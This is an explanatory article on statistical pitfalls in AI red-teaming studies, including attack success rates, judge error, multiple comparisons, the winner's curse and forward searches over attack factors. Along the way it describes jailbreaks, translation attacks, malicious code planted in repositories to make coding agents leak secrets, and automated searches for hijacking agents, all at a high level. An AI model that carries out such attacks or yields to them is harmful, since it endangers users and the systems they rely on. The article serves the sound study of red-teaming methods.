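# Multiple comparisons and pre-registration in AI red-teaming studies: how sweeps over attack settings inflate effects

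## What does a red-teaming study measure, and what is a sweep over attack settings?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the term as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. Language models are often tested with a jailbreak, which is a prompt or a whole conversation meant to draw out a response the model would otherwise refuse. If the model is an agent, which can run commands and use tools, the tester may instead plant malicious code in the files the agent works on.

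Red teamers used to report their findings mainly in words and examples. Most now also report a number, the attack success rate (ASR), and use it to rank attacks, models and defences. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an ASR in 66 of them.

### What the attack success rate counts

An ASR is a fraction, and studies differ over both its top and its bottom. One common version, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out formally, divides by goals. A goal is one harmful request from a fixed list of *n*. The tester may collect up to *K* responses to each, and a goal counts as a success if any of its responses passes:

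$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of goals with at least one success in } K \text{ responses}}{n}$$

Other studies divide by runs, where a run is one complete execution of the attack that ends in a yes-or-no verdict. The two versions can differ widely. If every attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Nguyen and colleagues set *p* at 1%, which makes the chance 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90, though each attempt is no more effective than before.

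Published figures do not always let a reader convert between failure rates per prompt and per response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and found that it did worse than a fixed refusal on four of the prompts. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, and nobody outside the company can work it out. Kaur also warns that when an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, they count as one trial.

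A study also needs a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The choice of judge can affect the result more than anything else in the study. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and ran them against three open-weight models. A keyword rule counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language model with a detailed scoring guide counted only 4 (2.7%). When they read 50 of the final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule had counted these as successes because it found no refusal in them.

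A judge that errs at the same rate everywhere distorts all success rates in the same way, which a comparison can often survive. Unequal error is worse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR as

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In their example two systems both have α = 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Its errors fall differently, though, so the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. The same can happen between two attacks on one system, if one of them produces rambling responses that the judge tends to misread. More runs do not help, since they only pin down the wrong number more exactly.

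### Factors, settings and cells

A researcher can vary many features of an attack, called attack factors, such as how many turns the conversation lasts, how often the attacker may retry, and how the request is phrased. A setting is one combination of values for these factors, and a cell is all the runs under one setting against one model. The baseline is the setting with which the researcher compares the others. A sweep is a set of experiments in which the researcher tries many settings and compares their success rates.

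A sweep can change one factor at a time or test every combination of factors. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) split multi-turn jailbreaks into five interchangeable parts and swap some of them one at a time while holding the rest fixed. They measure ASR as the share of 159 harmful behaviours that the attack elicits. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test every combination. They studied coding agents working in software repositories that contain malicious code, and varied what the user does: four types of task, four ways of phrasing the request (one of them the baseline) and three sets of standing instructions. That gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 settings. Each setting has 40 runs, one for every pairing of 20 repositories with two ways of hiding the code, for a total of 1,920 runs. They judge attack success mechanically, by checking whether a dummy server inside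 the test environment receives a planted secret.

Crossing the factors lets each comparison draw on runs from many cells. To compare task types, Zhu and colleagues pool all twelve cells that share a task, which gives about 480 runs per task type, whereas a claim about one of the 48 cells would rest on only 40. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, and in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug.

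### Finding an attack and measuring a factor

The same runs can show both whether an attack exists and how often attacks succeed. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped analyse a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models, and success rates differed between models.

One successful attack is enough to show that a vulnerability exists, provided the judge scored it correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of attack success rates (ASRs). The vulnerability is just as real if the tester tried a thousand settings and reported only the one that worked. A developer who wants to fix vulnerabilities may need only this kind of result.

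Measuring how much a factor changes the success rate is a different task from searching for an attack that works. A claim that longer conversations raise the success rate by 15 percentage points is about how the model tends to behave, so one striking transcript is hardly evidence for it. The discarded settings also matter, because they show how much success rates vary by chance and how many opportunities the researcher had to find a large difference by luck. If a study searches many settings and then reports the highest success rate as if it had set out to measure it, that rate tends to overstate how well the attack works.

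Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. Suppose a team tests a new jailbreak and an old one on the same system and gets attack success rates of 65% and 40%. "The new one succeeded more often in these tests" is a descriptive claim, and it is true. "The new one succeeds more often" is an inferential claim, because it extends beyond the tests the team ran. "The new one is superior" is an evaluative claim, which also assumes that success rate is the right criterion for judging jailbreaks.

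An inferential claim needs an estimand, which is the quantity the researcher wants to know and estimates from the data. For a setting in a sweep, the estimand is usually the probability that a run under that setting succeeds, taken over all the goals of interest and the randomness in the model's responses. For a factor, it is the difference between two such probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to specify what truly counts as success, which population of goals the test goals represent, and under what conditions the attacker works. If those conditions differ between the two attacks being compared, for instance because one had hundreds of attempts and the other had one, the difference in probabilities is not the effect of the factor, however many goals the study used.

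Even with a well-defined estimand, the estimate varies from one repetition to the next because most models generate text with some randomness. The same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes how an ASR can drop sharply when each verdict is based on ten evaluations instead of one, because the stricter criterion removes prompts that had passed once by chance. Statistical tests are meant to deal with this kind of variation.

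### Testing a difference between two cells

Take two cells of 100 independent runs each, chosen before anyone saw the data.

| Cell | Successes | Failures | ASR (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Variant | 35 | 65 | 35% |

The estimated effect is 15 percentage points. The null hypothesis is that both settings have the same probability of success. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test hold. The standard large-sample test for two proportions gives p ≈ 0.018. Researchers conventionally set a cut-off of 0.05 in advance and call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below that cut-off, so this result would qualify.

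*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misinterpretations of p-values and related statistics. The most common is probably that p = 0.018 means a 1.8% chance that the null hypothesis is true. This is wrong because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true. A false positive is a significant result where the true effect is zero. The 5% cut-off limits how often this happens over many valid uses of the test, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular finding is wrong. Greenland and colleagues also stress that a p-value depends on every other assumption used to calculate it. One of those assumptions is that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. A researcher who runs a dozen comparisons and presents only the best one violates that assumption, and the calculation doesn't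 correct for it.

A confidence interval conveys more than a p-value because it gives the range of effects compatible with the data at the chosen cut-off. For the two cells, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 27 percentage points, so the variant may help a great deal or hardly at all. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value over many valid uses of the procedure; any single interval either contains it or doesn't. The interval's width depends heavily on the number of runs. In a cell of 40 runs, the size that Zhu and colleagues used, 8 successes give an ASR of 20% with an interval from roughly 10% to 35%.

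Power is the probability, calculated before the study, that a test will reach significance if the effect has some stated size. If the true rates are 20% and 35%, 100 runs per cell give a power of about 66%, and reaching the usual target of 80% takes about 138. With 20 runs per cell, power falls to about 18%, so a non-significant result is no evidence that the factor does nothing. Rare outcomes need far more data. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, gives a power of only 22.6% to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

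### How often jailbreak papers test anything

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success rates*, listed 40 papers on the safety evaluation of language models and reported that approximately 5% used statistical tests. They first found four papers (10%) with statistics of any sort. One of the four applied a rank test to a question about privacy leakage, and another used statistics only to measure agreement between annotators. Machado and colleagues say that a rigorous analysis should drop both, which leaves two of 40, or 5%. But the remaining two papers report precision and recall, which describe how well a classifier sorts cases and do not test whether two success rates differ. Going by these descriptions, none of the 40 papers has a significance test of how the attack success rate changes between prompts.

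The list is short, and its criterion is narrow, since a paper could put error bars on its ASRs and still count as having no test. In a broader survey, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects. They found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is a higher share but still a low one. Developers' safety disclosures often omit the counts an outsider would need to run a test. Across nine disclosures, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

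Some of the newer papers do better. Zhu and colleagues report confidence intervals and tests, and Wan and colleagues compare models with Fisher's exact test and correct for the number of comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues ran no tests but state that they do not claim statistical significance for their differences. However, Zhu and colleagues chose their three non-baseline styles from fifteen because these had differed most from the baseline in a preliminary experiment. They then found a significant overall effect of phrasing at p = 0.048. How far to trust that p-value depends on whether the main experiment used fresh runs.

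### A sweep in which nothing works

Nobody knows the true success rates of attacks on real models, so it is hard to tell how far a sweep's results are from the truth. It is easier in an invented example, where the true rates are known. A researcher has a baseline attack with a true success rate of 20% and thinks of twelve variants, such as more turns, a different tone or another language. Each variant also has a true success rate of 20%, so the estimand, the difference from the baseline, is zero for all twelve.

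The researcher runs each of the thirteen cells 20 times, for 260 runs in all. The runs are independent, the judge makes no mistakes, and a cell's ASR is the share of its runs that succeed. The researcher sees only thirteen counts out of 20, and would naturally sort the variants by ASR and write up the top one.

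## Why does the best setting in a sweep look stronger than it is?

All thirteen settings in the invented sweep have a true success rate of 20%, so the thirteen counts differ only by chance. The researcher may wrongly declare that some variant beats the baseline. Much more often, the researcher reports too high a success rate for the top variant, which can happen without any significance test.

### The chance of at least one false positive

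Suppose the researcher tests each variant against the baseline at a significance level α of 0.05. If a variant has no effect, its test stays non-significant with probability 1 − α. If *m* such tests are independent, the probability that all of them stay non-significant is (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

If no setting has a real effect, the chance that at least one of twelve independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> = 46%. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests considered together. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* gives the rate for four tests as 19%, and for 48 tests it is 91%.

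The formula doesn't quite fit a sweep, because all twelve tests use the same 20 baseline runs. If the baseline happens to do badly, every variant looks good beside it. Clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group have the same structure. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* explains that sharing a control group makes at least one false positive less likely, but when one comparison gives a false positive, others probably do too. The expected number of false positives stays the same, as *The use of complex clinical trials* points out. In this sweep it is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6.

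With large cells of equal size, sharing the baseline lowers the chance of at least one false positive in twelve comparisons from 46% to about 32%, but raises the chance of three or more from 2% to about 7%. Several variants beating the baseline in the same sweep is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because a single baseline result that was low by chance could have produced all of those differences.

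### How high the best of twelve equal settings scores

The number of successes in one cell follows a binomial distribution with 20 runs and a success probability of 0.2. Write *F*(*k*) for the probability that a cell has at most *k* successes. The top variant has at most *k* successes only if all twelve variants do, which has probability *F*(*k*)<sup>12</sup>. The expected value of a count is the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on, so for *m* variants with *n* runs each

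$$E(\text{top count}) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left[1-F(k)^m\right]$$

| *k* | One cell has at most *k* | All twelve have at most *k* | Top cell has more than *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.630 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.804 | 0.073 | 0.927 |
| 6 | 0.913 | 0.337 | 0.663 |
| 7 | 0.968 | 0.676 | 0.324 |
| 8 | 0.990 | 0.887 | 0.113 |
| 9 | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

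The last column adds up to 4.06. The rows for *k* = 0, 1 and 2 add 1 each, and the rows above 10 add about 0.001. The expected top count is therefore 7.06 out of 20, or 35%.

So the researcher can expect to find a variant that beats the baseline's true rate by 15 percentage points, even though none of the variants has any effect. The top variant scores above its true rate in 99.6% of such sweeps, and in about a third of them it reaches 40% or more, at least twice the true rate. A significance test would often give some warning. If the top variant succeeds 7 times out of 20 and the baseline 4 times out of 20, the standard large-sample test gives p ≈ 0.29. But jailbreak papers rarely run such tests, and a reader who sees 35% next to 20% cannot tell that twelve useless variants would produce the same gap.

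With 10 runs per cell, the same sum gives 4.19 successes, or 42%. The next table shows the top cell's expected success rate for other sweep sizes, again with a true rate of 20% in every cell.

| Runs per cell | Best of 12 | Best of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 51% |
| 20 | 35% | 42% |
| 40 | 31% | 35% |
| 100 | 27% | 29% |

Quadrupling the number of settings raises the top observed rate about as much as halving the number of runs per setting. A researcher with a fixed budget who adds settings by cutting runs therefore raises the top rate in both ways. In Zhu and colleagues' grid of 48 settings with 40 runs each, the expected top rate would be 35% even if every cell's true rate were 20%, which is one reason to prefer their pooled comparisons to any single cell.

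These figures apply when luck is independent across cells. If every setting is tested on the same list of goals, some of the luck is shared, because an easy list raises every cell's result without helping any one of them rank first. The inflation relative to the other settings is then smaller than in the table.

### When some settings really work

A result chosen because it is the largest tends to overstate its true value. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to win it and overpay. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 paper by Capen and colleagues for the auction version, and later work on the same effect in genetics and clinical trials. Decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse, which Harrison and March described in 1984 and Smith and Winkler in 2006.

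In a real sweep some settings probably do work better than others, and the top one may owe its place partly to merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for separating merit from luck. Suppose that the true rates of *m* settings vary with standard deviation *s*, that luck adds an independent error with standard deviation *e* to each measured rate, and that both follow a normal distribution. The top setting's measured rate then exceeds its own true rate by an average of

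$$\kappa_m\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

Here κ<sub>*m*</sub> is the expected largest value among *m* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws, 1.63 for twelve and 1.77 for sixteen. The overstatement grows with the noise and the number of settings, and shrinks as the true differences between settings grow.

With 20 runs and a success rate near 20%, *e* is about 8.9 percentage points. If all settings have the same true success rate, *s* is zero and the formula gives an overstatement of 14.6 points for twelve settings. The exact value is slightly higher, at 15.3, because the binomial distribution is skewed. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the overstatement falls to 9.7 points. The top setting then leads the average setting by about 22 points, and about 12 of those reflect a difference in true rates.

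One strong variant among weak ones reduces the inflation further. If one variant has a true rate of 50% and the other eleven have 20%, with 20 runs each, the strong variant wins nearly nine sweeps out of ten, and the winner's measured rate exceeds its true rate by only 4 to 5 points on average. If the strong variant's true rate is 80%, it wins almost every time and the inflation almost disappears. The winner's curse is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an attack that succeeds in 18 runs out of 20 when nothing else succeeds in more than 6. It matters most when the leading settings are close together.

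Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had language models write four new versions of their own instructions at a time and keep the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test items. They then scored the instructions on 600 other items. In an analysis they added afterwards, they looked at 72 rewrites accepted in the first round, where no earlier selection could affect the result. With 16 test items, the gain on those items exceeded the gain on the 600 others by an average of 9.1 points. The excess fell to 3.2 points with 64 test items and 0.1 with 256. Their model of the effect had implied 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The agreement holds only on average. On one task with 16 test items, the excess was 12.9 points, while the model implied 7.0.

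On large benchmarks the problem is smaller but still there. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck adds between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score on 14 benchmarks. They compared 173 models on one of these, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two models tied for first at 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. As a check, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before their correction and by 0.73 after it. Under their model the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a cell with 20 runs should have a much larger bias than a benchmark with 500 tasks.

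Choosing results because they are significant inflates the estimated effect, just as choosing the largest does. In the simulations in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, the true difference was 1.0, but the average among significant results was about 1.4 when the power was 0.46 and about 1.8 when it was 0.22. A small study can reach significance only by overestimating the effect. For example, a variant might have a true success rate of 35% and the baseline 20%, with 20 runs of each. If the baseline succeeds 4 times, as expected, the variant needs 10 successes to reach p < 0.05. The estimated effect is then 30 percentage points, twice the true effect.

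Finding an effect in a small, noisy study does not show that the effect is strong. Researchers sometimes infer that it does, which *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes as a fallacy. A stricter threshold, such as one that corrects for multiple comparisons, lets through fewer false positives but inflates the surviving estimates more, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* notes for brain imaging.

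### Publishing the best of many variants

The best-documented dispute over this kind of selection in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

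To measure the effect of this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the site, raises this as an objection. Ordinary noise is still enough for the winner's curse, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores gains on average, whether or not the scores differ significantly.

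The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks as new votes come in. Most of this gap comes from what each side counts. Singh and colleagues' 20 variants differed in true quality, so some of the 50 points came from picking models that were better. LMArena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. When Singh and colleagues instead assumed 50 identical variants, they got 17.7 points. That figure relies on an approximation that overestimates the effect for 50 variants, and the exact constant gives about 14, close to LMArena's 11.

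Hu and Tang's formula can separate the real part of a lead from the part due to luck. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, 50 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting noise has a standard deviation of 6.3. The best-scoring variant then leads the average variant by about 47 points, of which roughly 43 are real and 4 are luck. LMArena is right that most of this lead isn't statistical bias. The lead can still be unfair to a competitor who was allowed only one submission, and Singh and colleagues press this separate complaint hardest.

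A red team that tries 50 attacks and reports the strongest has a similar problem, but a worse one, because nobody keeps running the attack after the paper is out unless another team decides to replicate it. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, keeps collecting votes on a model after its release, so the lucky part of the model's score shrinks. LMArena also promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if a company had tested more than ten variants at once.

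### Luck that a whole search shares

The calculations so far treat each run as a separate draw. Many red-teaming tools instead run a long automated search in which each step depends on earlier ones, so early luck can affect everything that follows. Much of that luck depends on the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so two searches with identical settings but different seeds can produce very different results.

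Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted the search algorithm Go-Explore to look for ways of hijacking an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They examined several design choices across 28 runs, but repeated only one comparison over multiple seeds, with five for each version. In one version, the algorithm decided whether two situations were the same by looking only at which tools the agent used. In the other, it also considered the user's messages. They counted findings, meaning episodes that set off a security detector.

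The counts ranged from 0 to 16. The simpler version averaged 1.8 findings with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the more detailed one averaged 4.6 across five seeds with a standard deviation of 6.0. The difference comes from a single seed, number 42, which produced 16 of the detailed version's 23 findings. The other four seeds averaged 1.75, practically the same as the simpler version. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the detailed version finds more than twice as much. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the seed mattered more than the design choice. They describe the spread as eightfold, although 16 is only about 3.5 times the average of 4.6.

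Seed 42 was also the only seed used in several of the paper's other comparisons. The paper reports that adding bonus rewards to the detailed version cut its findings from 16 to 1, a "collapse" of 94%. But 16 is the highest of five results, and from their average of 4.6 the fall would be 78%. With a standard deviation of 6.0 between seeds, a single result of 1 would be unremarkable even if the rewards had no effect. The winner's curse can make a change look helpful, but here it inflated the baseline and made the change look harmful.

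The number of runs in a cell of a sweep can therefore make its result look more precise than it is. A hundred attempts within one seeded search may carry little more information than a few independent ones. The noise *e* is then larger than the binomial formula implies, and so is the best setting's lead.

### Selecting for judge error

More runs reduce the random error in a measured attack success rate (ASR), but not the error from the judge's misclassifications. By Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, the expected ASR is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates and α is the true success rate, not the significance level. If TPR and FPR differ between settings, a sweep tends to pick the setting where the judge's errors inflate the ASR most.

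Take twelve variants with a true success rate of 20%. The judge accepts 90% of real successes under every variant. Under eleven of them it wrongly accepts 5% of failures, but the twelfth makes the model ramble, and the judge wrongly accepts 30% of rambling failures. The expected ASRs are:

- ordinary variants: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22%
- rambling variant: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 42%

With 20 runs per cell, the rambling variant ranks first in about six out of ten sweeps, because another variant sometimes scores higher by chance. With 200 runs per cell, it ranks first almost every time. The larger study is therefore more likely to select the wrong variant, and its p-value will be tiny. Repeating the winning setting on new runs would not expose the mistake if the same judge scores them. Only a better judge or people reading the responses could expose it.

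Judges seem to err more on some attacks than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that append nonsense characters may produce more of the confused responses that common judges mistake for successes. They also mention a study whose judge counted responses containing only special control symbols as successes until the researchers filtered them out.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of judges, published in October 2026, shows that a researcher who swept over its eight attacks and reported the best would have named a different one depending on the judge. Their translation attack ranked first by keyword matching, at 96.0%, and by a trained classifier, at 62.7%, but last by a stricter language-model evaluator, at 2.7%. An attack that rephrases requests persuasively ranked first by the stricter evaluator, at 52.7%, but scored only 6.7% with the classifier.

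Nguyen and colleagues did not check the stricter evaluator against human labels, so the true rate may not be 2.7%. But the responses that only translated the request back into English show that the keyword rule's figure is far too high, at least for the model that produced them.

Selection can also happen inside a single cell. If a goal counts as a success when any one of its responses passes, each response gives the judge another chance to err. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would pass 39.5% of goals after 50 independent responses each, even if no response were a real success. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, 100 times each with no attack. The keyword rule counted all 50 requests as successes, and the stricter evaluator counted half. When they read the responses themselves, using an informal standard,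 they counted about 42%. By that count, repetition did produce some real successes, but more than half of those the keyword rule counted were judging errors.

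## What changes when attack factors are searched one after another?

A researcher who sweeps over twelve variants compares each with the same baseline. In a forward search, the researcher instead keeps the best change found so far and tries further changes on top of it. This suits red teamers who want a strong attack, because the effects of different factors may add up and testing every combination takes many runs. Statisticians have long used the same approach in forward stepwise regression, which starts with an empty model and adds the best remaining predictor at each step.

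### The algorithm and what it costs

Suppose every attack factor is either on or off. The search then runs as follows:

1. Run the baseline, with all factors off.
2. Run one cell for each factor, with only that factor on.
3. Keep the factor with the highest success rate, provided it beats the baseline.
4. Run one cell for each remaining factor, added to the factors already kept, and again keep the best if it improves on the retained setting.
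5. Repeat step 4 until nothing improves or no factors remain.

With six factors, the rounds contain 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells, so a full search visits 21 cells beyond the baseline. A full factorial design, which runs every combination, has 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 cells including the baseline. In general, a search over *k* factors visits at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2 new cells, while the full design has 2<sup>*k*</sup> cells. For ten factors, the search visits at most 55 new cells and the full design has 1,024.

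Each of the 21 cells is also a look at the data, and so another chance for a lucky result to rank highest.

### A search in which nothing works

Take six factors, A to F, none of which has any effect. Every cell has a true success rate of 20% and 20 runs. The counts might come out like this:

| Round | Retained setting | Successes out of 20 in the new cells | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline (4) | A 2, B 5, C 4, D 7, E 3, F 4 | Keep D |
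| 2 | D (7) | D+A 3, D+B 4, D+C 8, D+E 2, D+F 5 | Keep D+C |
| 3 | D+C (8) | with A 5, with B 3, with E 6, with F 2 | Stop |

The researcher now has a two-factor attack that succeeds in 40% of runs, twice the baseline's rate, although neither factor does anything. The search even produced evidence against D, since all nine cells in rounds 2 and 3 had D switched on and together succeeded in 38 of 180 runs (21%), well below the 35% for which the researcher had kept D. But a paper that compares only the final setting with the baseline would report 8 out of 20 against 4 out of 20 and leave out the other 14 cells.

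This search was luckier than most, but such results are common. When no factor works, 80% of searches with these cell sizes adopt a useless factor in the first round, and 24% adopt at least two. The average search tests about 11 cells before it stops, and the setting it returns has an expected measured rate of 35%.

The researcher might instead complete all six rounds, building each round on the best cell of the previous one, and report the best cell overall. The expected reported rate is then the expected maximum of 21 cells, about 38%. If the researcher compares that cell with the baseline as though it were the only comparison, the standard large-sample test gives p < 0.05 in about 19% of searches. The test would wrongly favour a single variant chosen in advance only 2.5% of the time.

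### Running the retained setting again

In the example, D+C keeps its score of 8 for the rest of the search. A further factor that really raised the success rate to 30% would beat that score only 11% of the time, so designers of search algorithms often rescore the current candidate every round. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) explains that otherwise a search may get stuck for a long time on a candidate whose score was too high by luck, because new candidates look worse.

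Re-running the retained setting fixes that problem, but it also makes useless factors easier to adopt. When no factor has an effect, a fresh score for the retained setting is usually close to 20%, and the best of several new cells usually beats it. The share of searches that adopt at least two useless factors rises from 24% to 62%.

Re-scoring can also make it harder to find the best candidate. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analysed a simple search that randomly changes a string of *n* bits and keeps the change if the score is no worse. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a bit before scoring. They proved that the search stays efficient at noise rates up to a constant if it never re-scores the current string. With re-scoring, it stays efficient only if the noise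 rate shrinks roughly as 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. They explain that the search can recover from an inflated score by finding a string that really is that good, whereas each re-scoring can introduce a new error. In an attack search, no candidate that good may exist, and their theorem concerns finding the best candidate, not estimating how good it is.

The last re-run also gives a biased estimate. The search stops when no new cell beats the retained setting, which is more likely when that setting's latest score happens to be high. If the researcher re-runs a setting with a true rate of 20% and four new cells all fail to beat it, the expected score of that re-run is 29%. An unbiased estimate needs runs that could not have influenced the search, which a confirmatory run provides.

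Hu and Tang observed similar behaviour when language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. They use the term "lock-in" for the effect of an inflated score on later decisions. In their pre-registered runs, each search reused one small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 other items by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. One task, sorting bank customers' messages by intent, came close to the invented world where nothing works. With 16 items, the model's score on those items rose by 12.5 points, while its accuracy on the other items ended 0.6 points below where it started, a change within the margin of error.

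Hu and Tang also tried drawing new items every round, in one setting with three seeds, but this did not improve the final gain. When they scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items the search had never used, the reported gain was unbiased on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

A gain can replicate on fresh data even if the change that seemed to cause it had no effect. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a search over the prompts, token limits and other components around a fixed language model. The search found an improvement that replicated on a second set of questions. An audit later showed that the starting configuration produced no readable answers when re-evaluated on 556 questions, and that the software had been sending the model the correct answers. When Xu and Chen planted known defects in such a pipeline, the resulting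 distortion replicated in 9 of 20 cases. A red team has the same problem if its baseline attack fails for a technical reason, such as a token limit that cuts off responses. Any factor that avoids the limit will look like a better attack, however many times the team repeats the comparison.

### Why correcting the last round is not enough

A high count in any of the 15 cells could have become the headline result, so a researcher who corrects only for the cells in the round that produced the winner corrects for too few. In the example that would be five, because D+C won round 2. In a completed search the last round has only one cell, so correcting for that round alone changes nothing.

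Testing every acceptance decision is better, but the errors still add up over the search. *PACE* (2026) proposes such a test for self-improving agents and states that the test controls the error rate for each candidate, not for the whole run. Each useless candidate tested can add up to α to the expected number of useless changes accepted, so testing 21 useless candidates at α = 0.05 can lead to about one false acceptance on average. Even the guarantee for each candidate requires the researcher to fix the candidate before testing and use fresh data. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the researcher first chooses the best of several candidates or reuses test items from round to round.

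The classic demonstration is from 1983, when the statistician David Freedman generated data sets of pure noise, with 100 rows, one response variable and 50 unrelated predictors. He fitted a regression, kept the predictors that looked promising, and refitted the model to the same data. The second regression seemed to have real explanatory power.

A rerun in R-bloggers' *Freedman's paradox* (2017) shows how misleading the second fit can be. With all the predictors, the model explained 50% of the variation in the response on average, and the average overall p-value was 0.50, as expected for noise. After screening, the model explained only 31%, but the average p-value fell to 0.011 because it was calculated as if the surviving predictors were the only ones tried. A final comparison between a baseline and the winner of a forward search makes the same mistake.

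The selected effects are also too large. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, ran a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 useless predictors, and let a stepwise procedure add or drop predictors at a threshold of p = 0.15. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. With a threshold of 0.05, the intervals never contained zero, because a predictor with p below 0.05 has a 95% interval that excludes it. In another simulation, one predictor had a weak real effect of 0.05. When the procedure selected it, the average estimate was 0.168, more than three times the true value. Lukacs and colleagues stress that choosing a single best model by most other methods would give similar results, and that stepwise selection isn't the root of the problem.

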